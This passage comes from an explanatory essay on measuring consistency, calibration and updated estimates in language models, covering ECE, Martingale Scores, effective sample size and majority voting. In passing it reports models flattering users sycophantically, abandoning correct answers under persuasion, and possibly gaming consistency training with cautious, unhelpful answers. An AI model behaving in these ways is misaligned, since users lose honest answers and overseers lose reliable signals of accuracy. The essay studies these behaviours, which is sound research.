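| Mathematics, over several turns | 65.9 | 82.5 |
| Five other kinds of task, over several turns | 36.9 | 49.8 |
| Complete mathematics problem plus a wrong solution in the model's own turn | 33.0 | 89.3 |
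| Complete mathematics problem plus a wrong hint from the user | 63.1 | 88.3 |

The fourth row is closest to asking again in the same chat, because the model had all the evidence and could also see an earlier answer. But that answer was always wrong, so the drop to 33.0 doesn't show how much an ordinary first estimate would influence the second.

Prompting the untrained model to reset before answering raised its multi-turn mathematics score from 65.9 to 72.8, a smaller gain than training produced. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, training raised the same score by only 1.7 points, although that model improved by 15.9 points on the other tasks. Training also can't correct mistakes that the model makes with a complete prompt, since those answers are its target, so at best a second answer in an old chat becomes as good as one from a fresh context.

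### Training models to be consistent

A broader proposal appeared in August 2026. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train language models for self-consistency, by which they mean coherent behaviour across related inputs, not a majority vote over several answers. One version of their training objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \Big[\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1,\dots,x_n,\,y_1,\dots,y_n)\big]\Big]$$

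Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\mathcal{L}$ for an ordinary training objective, which rewards good answers one at a time. The function $\phi$ takes a group of questions $x$ and the model's answers $y$ together. It is 0 if the answers are consistent with each other and −1 if they aren't, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term.

Pres and colleagues mainly argue that ordinary training scores each answer alone, so it can't detect faults that only appear when answers are compared. A sycophantic reply, for example, may look reasonable until someone compares it with the reply to a user who holds the opposite opinion. They also argue that it's easier to judge whether two answers conflict than to write a correct one, and that this often doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Models trained for consistency would be more predictable and easier to audit, which could justify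 some loss of accuracy in high-stakes work. They don't want models to be perfectly consistent, and they acknowledge that the training could make models too rigid for tasks that depend on context.

Such training would make agreement a weaker sign of accuracy. Agreement between fresh answers indicates accuracy only to the extent that a model's answers vary more when it is wrong. Suppose its usual answer is right on 70% of questions, and two fresh answers agree on 90% of those questions but on only 50% of the others. When the two agree, the usual answer is right 81% of the time. Now suppose training raises the two agreement rates to 98% and 95% without correcting any answers. The usual answer is then right only 71% of the time when the two agree, barely above the 70% for all questions.

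Pres and colleagues recognise the related danger that a model could satisfy the consistency term with cautious, unhelpful answers. For instance, a forecaster that always answers 50% passes Paleka and colleagues' negation and rewording checks. Pres and colleagues therefore want to combine consistency training with ordinary training on correct or helpful answers. That should limit the problem where the truth is known, but on open questions like the bridge, training could still make a wrong answer more stable.

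Greater consistency can also come from learning to forecast better. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on the outcomes of forecasts reduced contradictions without targeting them. A developer could distinguish this from consistency that was trained in directly by reserving some kinds of check for testing. Paleka and colleagues found that adjusting a model's forecasts to satisfy one rule did not reliably improve its accuracy or its performance on other rules, which suggests that the reserved checks would remain informative.

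## Probing calibration and updated estimates

A calibration probe, unlike a consistency check, needs many questions with known answers, because a single forecast about a bridge can't show whether a model is well calibrated. A few hundred past forecasts about construction projects would be enough.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE, the weighted average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins:

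$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m \rvert$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $n_m$ is the number in bin $m$, and $\text{acc}_m$ and $\text{conf}_m$ are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Researchers often use ten bins of equal width.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident in 50 of its answers, and 35 of those are right. It is 60% confident in the other 50, and 30 of those are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 points in the first bin and zero in the second, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.10.

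A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the same model gave 65% confidence for every answer, its ECE would be zero, because 65 of its 100 answers are right. Researchers therefore often also report the AUROC, which is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is about 0.55 in the example and would be 0.5 if every answer got 65%.

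Small samples also inflate the ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 70% confidence, its accuracy on them will differ from 70% by about 11 points on average, just by chance.

### Four ways to ask for confidence

When a model states its confidence, the figure depends on what the model can see at that moment:

| When the model states its confidence | What it measures | How an answer can distort it |
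|---|---|---|
| Before answering | The chance that the model will get this question right | No answer is visible yet |
| In the same reply, after the answer | The chance that this answer is right | The model has just committed to the answer |
| Later in the same chat | The chance that this answer is right | The answer appears as the model's own, and the request may suggest doubt |
| In a fresh context that shows the answer as a candidate from an unstated source | The chance that this answer is right | The model may find an answer more plausible just because it is shown |

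*CALIBER* (2026) explains that a model's confidence should sometimes differ before and after answering, because the model has different information at each point. If a model gets a question right in 60% of fresh contexts, its ideal confidence before answering is 60%. After a wrong answer, the ideal is close to zero if the model can recognise the mistake. A change in confidence is therefore not in itself a sign of bias.

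For the last method, a request could read, "A candidate answer to this question is B. How likely is it that B is correct?" It shouldn't include the phrase "your answer" or mention an earlier attempt. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used a similar separate request, which showed the question, the options and the model's answer, and asked for one of ten levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

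#### The same answer in two places

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the last two methods closely. They gave six open-weight models four-option questions and asked for confidence in each option in turn. In one condition, the option appeared as the model's own earlier reply. In the other, a single user message contained both the question and the option, without naming a source. The table shows how much higher confidence was when the answer appeared as the model's own, in percentage points:

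| How the model expressed confidence | Average of six open-weight models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability of "true" | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| A stated percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Words from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

This agrees with the 0.21 rise that Kumaran and colleagues measured in Gemma. Sycophancy can't easily explain it, since a sycophantic model should have favoured the answer in the user's message. But the wording also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the answer's position.

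Moving the answer into the user's message also reduced the ECE, by 0.10 to 0.26 on average for the open-weight models. That improvement may not carry over fully to ordinary use. The researchers asked about all four options, only one of which was right, so the ideal average confidence was 25%. The models' average confidence was far above that in both conditions, so almost anything that lowered it would have improved the ECE. A user normally asks only about the answer the model chose, which is right more often.

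Kim and Kang (2026) seem to report the opposite in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. When they supplied a model's own answer again without saying who wrote it, confidence changed by at most 0.022. But they put the answer at the start of the model's reply, where it had been originally, so they didn't test moving it out of the model's turn.

The paper's main result concerns confidence read from token probabilities. The same answers had an average confidence of 0.149 when they followed only the bare question and 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had produced them. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed whether token probability or stated confidence was better calibrated. Comparing calibration between an old chat and a fresh context is therefore informative only if the tester measures confidence the same way in both.

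Additional context can also raise a model's confidence when the work it is judging stays the same. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models' average confidence in the same partial solutions was higher in the other contexts tested than in the baseline context.

### Asking for confidence without an answer

Another way to keep a model's answer from influencing its stated confidence is to ask for the confidence first. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, call this Answer-Free Confidence Estimation. They showed a model ten questions and asked how many it could answer correctly. In a separate prompt, they asked it to answer the questions.

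They tested three models on physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school, college and expert level. The table shows the average ECE in percentage points, calculated from the paper's results for the nine combinations of subject and level:

| Model | Confidence given with each answer | Number correct, estimated after answering ten | Number correct, estimated without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
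| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

The last two columns are the fairest comparison, because the model gives a number out of ten in both. For GPT-4o, leaving out the answers reduced the ECE by about 5 points, less than the roughly 10 points suggested by the first column. The paper's text reports a 58.4% reduction for GPT-4o from the first column to the last, but its detailed results give that figure for Claude 3 Sonnet and 43% for GPT-4o.

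The method worked best on hard questions, where the models had been very overconfident. But on college biology, where Llama got 90% right, its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 1.4 to 17.1. Part of the benefit may therefore come from lower confidence overall rather than better judgement of each question. A single estimate for ten questions also can't show which answers to distrust.

More recent evidence supports asking for confidence after the model answers. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared how confident GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open-weight models were in a single answer before and after giving it. Confidence after answering was usually better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The improvement was modest overall and largest in mathematics, where working through a problem can reveal how hard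 it is.

These findings are compatible, because an answer can give the model useful information about the question and also make it too confident. Showing the answer as a candidate in a fresh context could preserve much of that information without the overconfidence. If the working matters, the tester can include it too, though the model may then repeat any faulty argument in it.

### Calibration over several turns

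A model may be well calibrated in its first reply but not in later ones. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (April 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues proposed ECE@T, which is the ECE calculated only from replies at turn $T$ of many conversations. Pooling the turns can hide errors. Suppose a model is 70% confident throughout but is right 80% of the time at the first turn and 60% at the second. With equal numbers of replies at each turn, pooled accuracy is 70% and the pooled error is zero, although confidence is off by ten percentage points at each turn.

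The researchers asked three small open-weight models factual questions from three datasets, then sent a message that tried to persuade them to change their answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, they measured confidence from the probability of the reply's tokens, adjusted for length:

| Dataset | ECE at the first turn | ECE at the second turn |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 6.4% | 26.4% |
| SciQ | 7.3% | 21.6% |
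| Natural Questions | 24.1% | 35.0% |

The pooled ECE on TriviaQA was only 9.4%, which would have hidden most of the problem. Among conversations in which confidence rose, an average of 23.7% had gone from a correct answer to a wrong one. Calibration didn't always get worse. Gemma 2 9B's stated confidence on Natural Questions was equally poorly calibrated at both turns, with an ECE of about 48%.

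Zhang, Li and colleagues then trained a small network to predict accuracy from each model's internal state at each turn. The network reduced second-turn ECE to between 2.3% and 9.2%, but it requires training data with known answers and access to the model's internals. The second turn always contained persuasion, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the harm came from the visible first answer.

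Adding an uninformative turn can help isolate the effect of a longer chat. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models clues to a hidden object or city one at a time. In some conversations, they replaced the latest clue with an exchange such as "Is this a valid hint?" and "Yes". Confidence should rise after a real clue but not after such an exchange. Common measures of confidence tracked the clues poorly. In the game with hidden objects, Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence tended to fall slightly as clues accumulated.

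Those researchers also compared the dialogues with summaries that presented the same clues in one turn. Accuracy was similar, but confidence followed a very different pattern. The dialogues printed in the paper include clues but none of the model's earlier guesses, so the format alone can apparently affect confidence.

#### Confidence in debates

Debates make it possible to detect overconfidence without knowing the right answer, since both sides can't be likely to win. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, held 60 debates between ten models on six policy motions. Each debate had three rounds, and after each of its speeches a model privately gave its chance of winning. The researchers then ran 60 more debates in each of three variations, in which every model faced a copy of itself:

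| Debate | Average confidence after the opening | Average confidence after the final speech |
|---|---|---|
| Against another model | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Against a copy | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Against a copy, told its chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Against a copy, with both sides' confidence public | 63.5% | 74.2% |

Average confidence across both sides should be 50% in every row. In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended at least 75% confident of winning. Telling models they had a 50% chance of winning removed the initial overconfidence on average, but confidence still rose, mostly between the opening and the rebuttal.

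A model gave its confidence before seeing its opponent's speech for that round, so it had always read one more speech from its own side. That might explain some optimism but not the increase, because one extra speech matters less as the debate goes on. Prasad and Nguyen didn't test models with their earlier speeches removed, so the increase could come from a model's own arguments, its role as advocate or its earlier confidence.

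### When new evidence arrives

Sometimes the user wants an updated estimate rather than a fully independent one. If a safety inspector publishes a report on the bridge, the user wants to know how far the 70% estimate should move. The new estimate should still depend on the old evidence, so it will normally be related to the old estimate.

A rational forecaster can't predict the direction in which its estimate will move on average. Probability theory calls this the martingale property. If $b_0$ is the estimate now and $b_1$ is the estimate after the next piece of evidence, then

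$$E[b_1 \mid b_0] = b_0$$

Suppose the forecaster thinks the bridge has an 80% chance of passing its inspection, which would raise the estimate to 80%, and a 20% chance of failing, which would lower it to 30%. The average of the future estimates is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30%, or 70%. The estimate is certain to move, but the expected change is zero. If the forecaster expected an average of 75%, its current estimate should already be 75%.

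He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this property into a test. Over many questions, they fit a line that predicts the change in an estimate from its starting value. The slope is the Martingale Score:

$$M = \frac{\text{Cov}(b_1 - b_0,\; b_0)}{\text{Var}(b_0)}$$

A positive score means that high estimates tend to rise and low ones to fall, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. A negative score means that estimates tend to move toward the middle, which may indicate overreaction to new evidence.

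They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on forecasts, contested opinions and decisions about whether to accept academic papers. When models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for academic papers and 0.103 for opinions. A score of 0.037 means the change in an 80% estimate at each reasoning step is about 2 points higher than the change in a 20% estimate. Forecasts tended to be less accurate when scores were further from zero.

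GPT-4o produced these estimates, not the models that did the reasoning. It read each chain of reasoning and gave a probability for every step in a single reply, so it could see its earlier figures as it wrote the later ones. It was also prompted to give its own assessment as an outside observer, which may differ from the belief of the model that did the reasoning. If early steps sound more tentative than that model's actual view, the estimates will become more extreme as the reasoning proceeds, producing a positive score even if the model didn't misuse any evidence.

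#### A correction for noise

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) found the opposite tendency. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose chemical and biological experiments in rounds and saw the results after each round. Another model read their reasoning and estimated how likely they thought each option, such as a particular ligand, was to be in the best combination.

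Random error in these readings biases the Martingale Score downward. If a reading is too high by chance, the next one will probably be lower, even if the underlying belief hasn't changed. In a simulation of a perfectly rational agent with noisy readings, the ordinary score was −0.035, a false sign of overreaction.

Their correction uses the reading from one round earlier, $b_{t-1}$, whose error should have nothing to do with the errors in the two readings that make up the change:

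$$\tilde{M} = \frac{\text{Cov}(b_{t+1} - b_t,\; b_{t-1})}{\text{Cov}(b_t,\; b_{t-1})}$$

The correction brought the simulated agent's score to +0.002, indistinguishable from zero. The language models' scores stayed negative, so noise alone didn't explain their apparent overreaction. Their beliefs moved roughly three times as far after the first results as after later ones.

The correction doesn't overturn the earlier study. Independent noise pushes the score down, so it can't have produced positive scores, and an error that GPT-4o repeated at every step would only have moved them closer to zero. The tasks also differed, since models in the earlier study mostly reasoned without receiving new information, whereas those choosing experiments received data in every round. Models may stick to their views while reasoning alone and still give new results too much weight.

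### Why a score of zero can mean copying

The same noise makes the Martingale Score misleading for repeated questions. Suppose a user asks each of many questions twice in fresh contexts, with no new evidence. Let $\theta$ be the model's average answer to a question, and let $\varepsilon_0$ and $\varepsilon_1$ be the independent random deviations of the two replies:

$$b_0 = \theta + \varepsilon_0, \qquad b_1 = \theta + \varepsilon_1$$

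The change is $\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_0$, since $\theta$ cancels out. Its covariance with $b_0$ is $-\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the deviations. If $V$ is the variance of $\theta$ between questions, the score is

$$M = -\frac{\sigma^2}{V + \sigma^2}$$

This score equals minus the noise share, the proportion of the variance in first answers that comes from random variation. If the model's average answers have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across questions, and single answers have a standard deviation of 10 points around those averages, the score is −100/(400 + 100), or −0.2. That looks like overreaction even though nothing is wrong with the model's judgement.

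If the model instead copies its first answer exactly, every change is zero and so is the score. Copying therefore looks perfectly rational on this test, even if the model ignored the question, and answering afresh looks biased. If the model copies with probability $c$ and otherwise answers afresh, the score is $-(1-c)$ times the noise share. With a noise share of 0.2, copying at $c = 0.8$ changes the score from −0.2 to −0.04.

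Akke and colleagues' correction works for three fresh answers, because their deviations are unrelated, but fails in a chat where each answer may copy the one before, because the deviations then carry over. With $c = 0.5$ and the same variances, the corrected score is about −0.06 even though no evidence has arrived. The corrected score is zero again if each answer copies the previous one exactly.

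*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale property to a model's beliefs as its own answers accumulate. When the property holds, the beliefs settle to a limit, which the paper treats as the model's final belief. A model that always repeats its first answer also satisfies the property, so this kind of stability is not evidence that the later answers are independent of the first.

### Recording a blinded and an informed update

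The solution is to vary whether the model sees its old estimate separately from what evidence it sees. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting system that can hide the old estimate. The system summarises the evidence so far along with a running probability, and one version removes the probability from the summary before the model weighs new evidence, so that the old forecast can't affect that judgement.

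For the bridge, the user would run four sets of requests, each in fresh contexts prepared as described earlier. All four include the original documents. Two add the inspector's report, and two state the old estimate of 70%. The averages might be:

| | Original documents | Original documents and the inspector's report |
|---|---|---|
| Old estimate hidden | 62% | 48% (blinded update) |
| Old estimate shown | 69% | 60% (informed update) |

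The report lowers the estimate by 14 points when the old figure is hidden and by 9 when it is shown. In the left column, which is a control without new evidence, showing the old estimate raises the answer by 7 points, although it adds no information beyond what is in the documents.

The influence of the old estimate can be expressed as a weight:

$$w = \frac{\text{informed} - \text{blinded}}{\text{old} - \text{blinded}}$$

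A weight of 0 means seeing the old estimate made no difference, and 1 means the model kept it. In the right column, the weight is (60 − 48)/(70 − 48), or about 0.55. The weight becomes unreliable when the old estimate is close to the blinded one, because the denominator is nearly zero.

The blinded update of 48% is the better choice unless the 70% is based on work that the user can't supply again. In that case, some of the 12-point difference may be justified. The user can find out which kind of update is more accurate by comparing their Brier scores over many resolved questions.

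The same records allow a fairer Martingale Score for the blinded updates. The user draws two fresh estimates from the original documents for each question, $b_0$ and $b_0'$, and one estimate $b_1$ after the new evidence:

$$M' = \frac{\text{Cov}(b_1 - b_0,\; b_0')}{\text{Cov}(b_0,\; b_0')}$$

Because $b_0'$ has its own random deviation, noise no longer pushes the score below zero. For informed updates, a score of zero could still mean that the model copied the old estimate, so the user also needs to compare results with the old estimate hidden and with it shown.

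As with repeated calls, the user should decide in advance which update to act on, and save both.

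## Resampling and averaging

An average of several estimates is more accurate than the individual estimates when errors in opposite directions cancel. Psychologists have averaged guesses from a single person to study how much error can cancel when every estimate comes from the same source.

### Two guesses from one person

Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people eight general-knowledge questions and then, without warning, asked for a second, different guess at each. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate overall than a single guess. Another group made its second guesses three weeks later and gained more from averaging. Vul and Pashler attribute the larger gain to the delay, which weakens the anchoring effect of the first guess and so makes the second more independent. According to teaching material from McGraw Hill, a preregistered replication by Steegen and colleagues in 2014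 also found that the average was more accurate than either guess alone.

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, explain the benefit of averaging through bracketing, where one guess is too high and the other too low. Suppose the true value is 100. Guesses of 110 and 120 are off by 15 on average, and so is their mean of 115. Guesses of 110 and 80 are also off by 15 on average, but their mean of 95 is off by only 5. When two guesses bracket the truth, their average is closer than the first guess as long as the second guess's error is less than three times the first's.

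Herzog and Hertwig then tried to make bracketing more common. They asked 101 students to estimate the dates of 40 historical events and later to estimate them again. Half of the students guessed again without seeing their first guesses. The others saw their first guesses and were told to assume that each was wrong, think of reasons why, and make a new estimate on that basis.

| First guess averaged with | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | Pairs that bracketed the truth |
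|---|---|---|
| The same person's repeated guess | 0.3 | 7.9% |
| The same person's guess after assuming the first was wrong | 4.1 | 13.6% |
| Another person's first guess | 7.1 | 17.6% |

The students who argued against their first guesses also had a different incentive, since their chance of a prize depended on the better of their two guesses. The incentive doesn't explain the result, because another group with the same incentive but no special instruction gained only 0.7 points.

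The way Herzog and Hertwig measured the gain is a more serious problem. They took each person's median improvement over the 40 questions, which is zero for anyone who repeats their first answer on most of them. Critics reanalysed the data with measures that don't depend on repeated answers, and the difference between the two instructions disappeared. The dispute is more about the special instruction than about averaging itself. Herzog and Hertwig (2013) cite eight studies, the earliest from 1932, in support of averaging one person's estimates.

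Even if the instruction works, it doesn't produce an independent re-estimate, because the second guess is a response to the first. It might also make a language model's estimate worse, since several models abandon correct answers when a user challenges them.

Repeated guesses by one person also soon stop adding new information. In three contests at a Dutch casino chain, the average of many guesses by one person was barely more accurate than the average of two guesses by different people, even when time passed between the one person's guesses.

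### Effective sample size

A short calculation shows why extra guesses from one source add so little. Suppose $n$ answers have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and any two of those errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of their sum consists of $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, each equal to $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average error:

$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1 + (n-1)\rho\big]$$

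With independent errors it would be $\sigma^2/n$. The effective sample size is the number of independent answers that would give the same variance:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Ten answers with a pairwise correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ have an effective sample size of 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent answers. As the number of answers grows, the effective sample size approaches $1/\rho$, so at this correlation it can never exceed 2.

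*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) also calculates that, with a correlation of $\rho$ between answers, the $n$th answer adds approximately $(1-\rho)/[1+(n-1)\rho]^2$ of an independent answer. Even at a correlation of 0.1, the tenth answer adds about a quarter of an independent answer, and the hundredth adds less than a hundredth.

#### Independent draws with correlated errors

Separate calls are independent draws, but their errors still correlate across questions, because all draws on a question share part of their error, as in Fortuna and Bertalanič's decomposition. If the shared part has variance $V_c$ across questions and the deviation of a single draw has variance $V_u$, the correlation is

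$$\rho = \frac{V_c}{V_c + V_u}$$

Suppose a model's average answer is typically 20 percentage points from the truth, and single answers have a standard deviation of 10 points around that average. The correlation is 400/500, or 0.8. More calls then have these effects:

| Calls | Uncertainty about the model's average answer | Typical distance between the result and the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 points | 22.4 points |
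| 10 | 3.2 points | 20.2 points |
| 100 | 1.0 point | 20.0 points |

The formula leaves out any bias that is the same on every question. Averaging can't remove this bias either, but a user with enough resolved questions can estimate and subtract it.

Bay and Yearick checked both halves of this explanation on real data from a small Llama model, which had attempted the same 500 mathematics problems in five separate sessions. The model's success rate on a given problem hardly changed between sessions, and this variation produced a correlation of only 0.0007. Across problems, the correlation between two attempts at the same problem was 0.40, because some problems were much harder for the model than others.

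### What ten ratings are worth

The current version of *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* measures the effective sample size for seven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models judged whether a proposed answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer, and they rated each item ten times. On a set in which about half the proposed answers were correct, ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, depending on the model and the prompt. The table shows some of the results for the benchmark's own prompt:

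| Model | Correlation | Worth of ten ratings | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.50 | 1.81 | 1.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.72 | 1.34 | 1.39 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.80 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.88 | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.13 |

On a harder set, the ceiling was sometimes higher but never exceeded 3.13. The ceilings hold only if the correlation measured with ten ratings stays the same with more ratings.

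An accurate model can have a low effective sample size. Of the seven models, Gemma 4 26B made the fewest errors and Gemma 3 1B made by far the most, yet their ceilings are almost identical. Both nearly always repeat their first rating, so there is little point in asking either one again.

Ignoring the correlation among the ten ratings typically makes the calculated standard error about 2.7 times too small, so the results look far more certain than they are.

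The same paper simulates a judge that wrongly accepts 15% of bad items and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. The table compares the accuracy of a single rating with that of a majority vote over ten:

| Correlation | Single rating | Majority of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.3% | 99.6% |
| 0.25 | 86.5% | 92.7% |
| 0.50 | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| 0.75 | 86.2% | 86.7% |
| 0.90 | 86.5% | 86.5% |

The seven models all had correlations of at least 0.5 on the balanced set, where the vote gains about two points at most.

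### When more votes make an answer worse

A majority vote can also make an answer less accurate. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A majority vote of three answers is right 35% of the time, a vote of eleven 25%, and a vote of 101 only about 2%. As the number of votes grows, the result settles on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct.

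Accuracy over a set of questions therefore levels off at the share whose most common answer is right. Bay and Yearick call this the modal ceiling. They measured it on 256 attempts by Llama 3.2 1B at each of those 500 mathematics problems. At least one attempt was correct on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct on only 45%. The vote's accuracy reached that level after about 64 attempts and changed little afterwards.

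Voting still helped here because a single attempt was right only about 27% of the time. Many of the gains came from problems the model usually got wrong. Its wrong answers there were scattered over many values, so the correct answer could be the most common one with less than half the votes.

In these data, overall accuracy levelled off but did not fall, so the harm in the paper's title occurs on individual questions. The models are also small or old, and a stronger model would level off at a higher accuracy.

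How many attempts to request depends on what the user wants to do with the answers. If the user can check answers reliably, for example by running code against good tests, more attempts keep helping because only one has to succeed. Without such a check, the vote usually settles within a few dozen attempts. A user who wants to know a model's average accuracy on a kind of task should spend the money on more questions rather than more attempts at each one. In the data that Bay and Yearick analysed, 10,000 attempts at each problem were only about as informative for that purpose as two independent ones.

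### Separate calls, repeated turns and several estimates in one reply

A user can collect ten answers in separate calls, over ten turns of a chat, or in a single reply. Only separate calls give independent draws. Over repeated turns, the model can see its earlier answers and may choose new ones to balance them, as GPT-4o did with random digits, so the spread of the answers partly reflects the chat history.

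Asking for several estimates in one reply has the same problem, because the model can see its earlier estimates as it writes each new one. An example in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) shows what this can look like. A model read about a keen birdwatcher and gave a 2% chance that he was a truck driver who belonged to a birdwatching club. Asked in a separate call for five estimates with weights, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. The five numbers look like a range drawn around one judgement, and their weighted average is almost the same as the single answer.

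This format resembles Verbalized Sampling, which asks for several candidates with their probabilities in one reply. According to Jhang, it is meant to counter mode collapse, a model's tendency to keep producing the same typical output. It therefore suits tasks such as suggesting names for the bridge, where the user wants variety and repeated calls would give much the same suggestions. Variety alone doesn't make the average of several forecasts more accurate, and candidates the model writes to differ from each other can't show how much its answers would vary over separate calls.

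#### Tests on current models

Jhang published a plan for testing the five-estimate format on October 22, 2026. Its six model configurations included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two levels of reasoning. Each item went to a model in separate calls, one asking for a single number and another for five weighted estimates. The tasks tested for anchoring, hindsight bias and several other errors of judgement.

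Of the 45 preregistered tests, 11 confirmed an effect after Jhang allowed for missing answers. At least six of the 11 don't count as successes for the format because they concern only single estimates, for example whether the answers change when a model judges related events together instead of separately.

Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had decided in advance would matter, and it was harmful. It occurred on a task in which the models learned what had happened in a short story and then stated how likely that event was, so the right answer was close to 100%. Asking GPT-OSS-120B for five estimates raised its average error on this task by 10.7 points, while the same request lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's error by 4.2 points.

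Anchoring results also differed between models, though these comparisons were not among the confirmed tests. With five estimates, Qwen3-8B's anchoring index for random numbers fell from 0.95 to 0.34, while GPT-OSS-120B's rose from 0.04 to 0.20. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed little anchoring on random numbers in the first place.

#### The cost of asking for weights

In a follow-up experiment, Jhang separated the effect of requesting weights from the effect of using them. It involved four smaller models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 26B, and problems with exact answers. In one kind, the model had to update a probability after new evidence. In the other, it had to combine the success rates of two groups, which the problem described either as successes or as failures. The table shows the average errors in percentage points, along with the gap between answers to the two descriptions:

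| Request | Error in updating | Error in combining rates | Gap between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Step-by-step arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates, no weights | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights raised the three measures by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 points. But the results were almost the same whether Jhang then used a model's weights or weighted its estimates equally. The harm therefore came from asking for weights, which changed the estimates themselves.

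Several weighted estimates beat a single estimate at combining rates, but most of the gain came from Gemma 4 26B, whose error fell by 31.5 points. Step-by-step arithmetic did best throughout, though that advantage may not carry over to a forecast about the bridge, which nobody can calculate exactly.

### How much do different models share?

If copies of one model make the same errors, one remedy is to ask other models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much this helps. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The three datasets had 1,000 items each, and 100 people had labelled each item.

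On the main dataset, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items, whereas independent models with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The first five models supplied 90% of that effective total of 2.18 votes. More sophisticated ways of combining votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

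The panel was only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge on one dataset, and 6.5 and 2.5 points less accurate on the other two. This comparison slightly favours the single judge, because a user without labelled examples wouldn't know which judge was best. Some of the shared errors may reflect real ambiguity, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed and counted a model as wrong whenever it differed from the majority.

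Different models may make even more similar forecasting errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved yes/no questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, which makes three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. At 0.2, three people would be equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters.

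The 0.77 overstates how many mistakes the models share. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, so an unpredictable outcome affects every forecaster's error in the same way. Two forecasters who correctly give every coin flip a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors, though neither made a mistake. But all three models did overestimate the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average, and averaging their forecasts would leave most of that shared bias in place.

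### Lowering the shared error

An exact identity shows what a combination of forecasts needs. Let $p_1, \dots, p_B$ be the forecasts, $\bar p$ their average, and $y$ the outcome (1 or 0). Then

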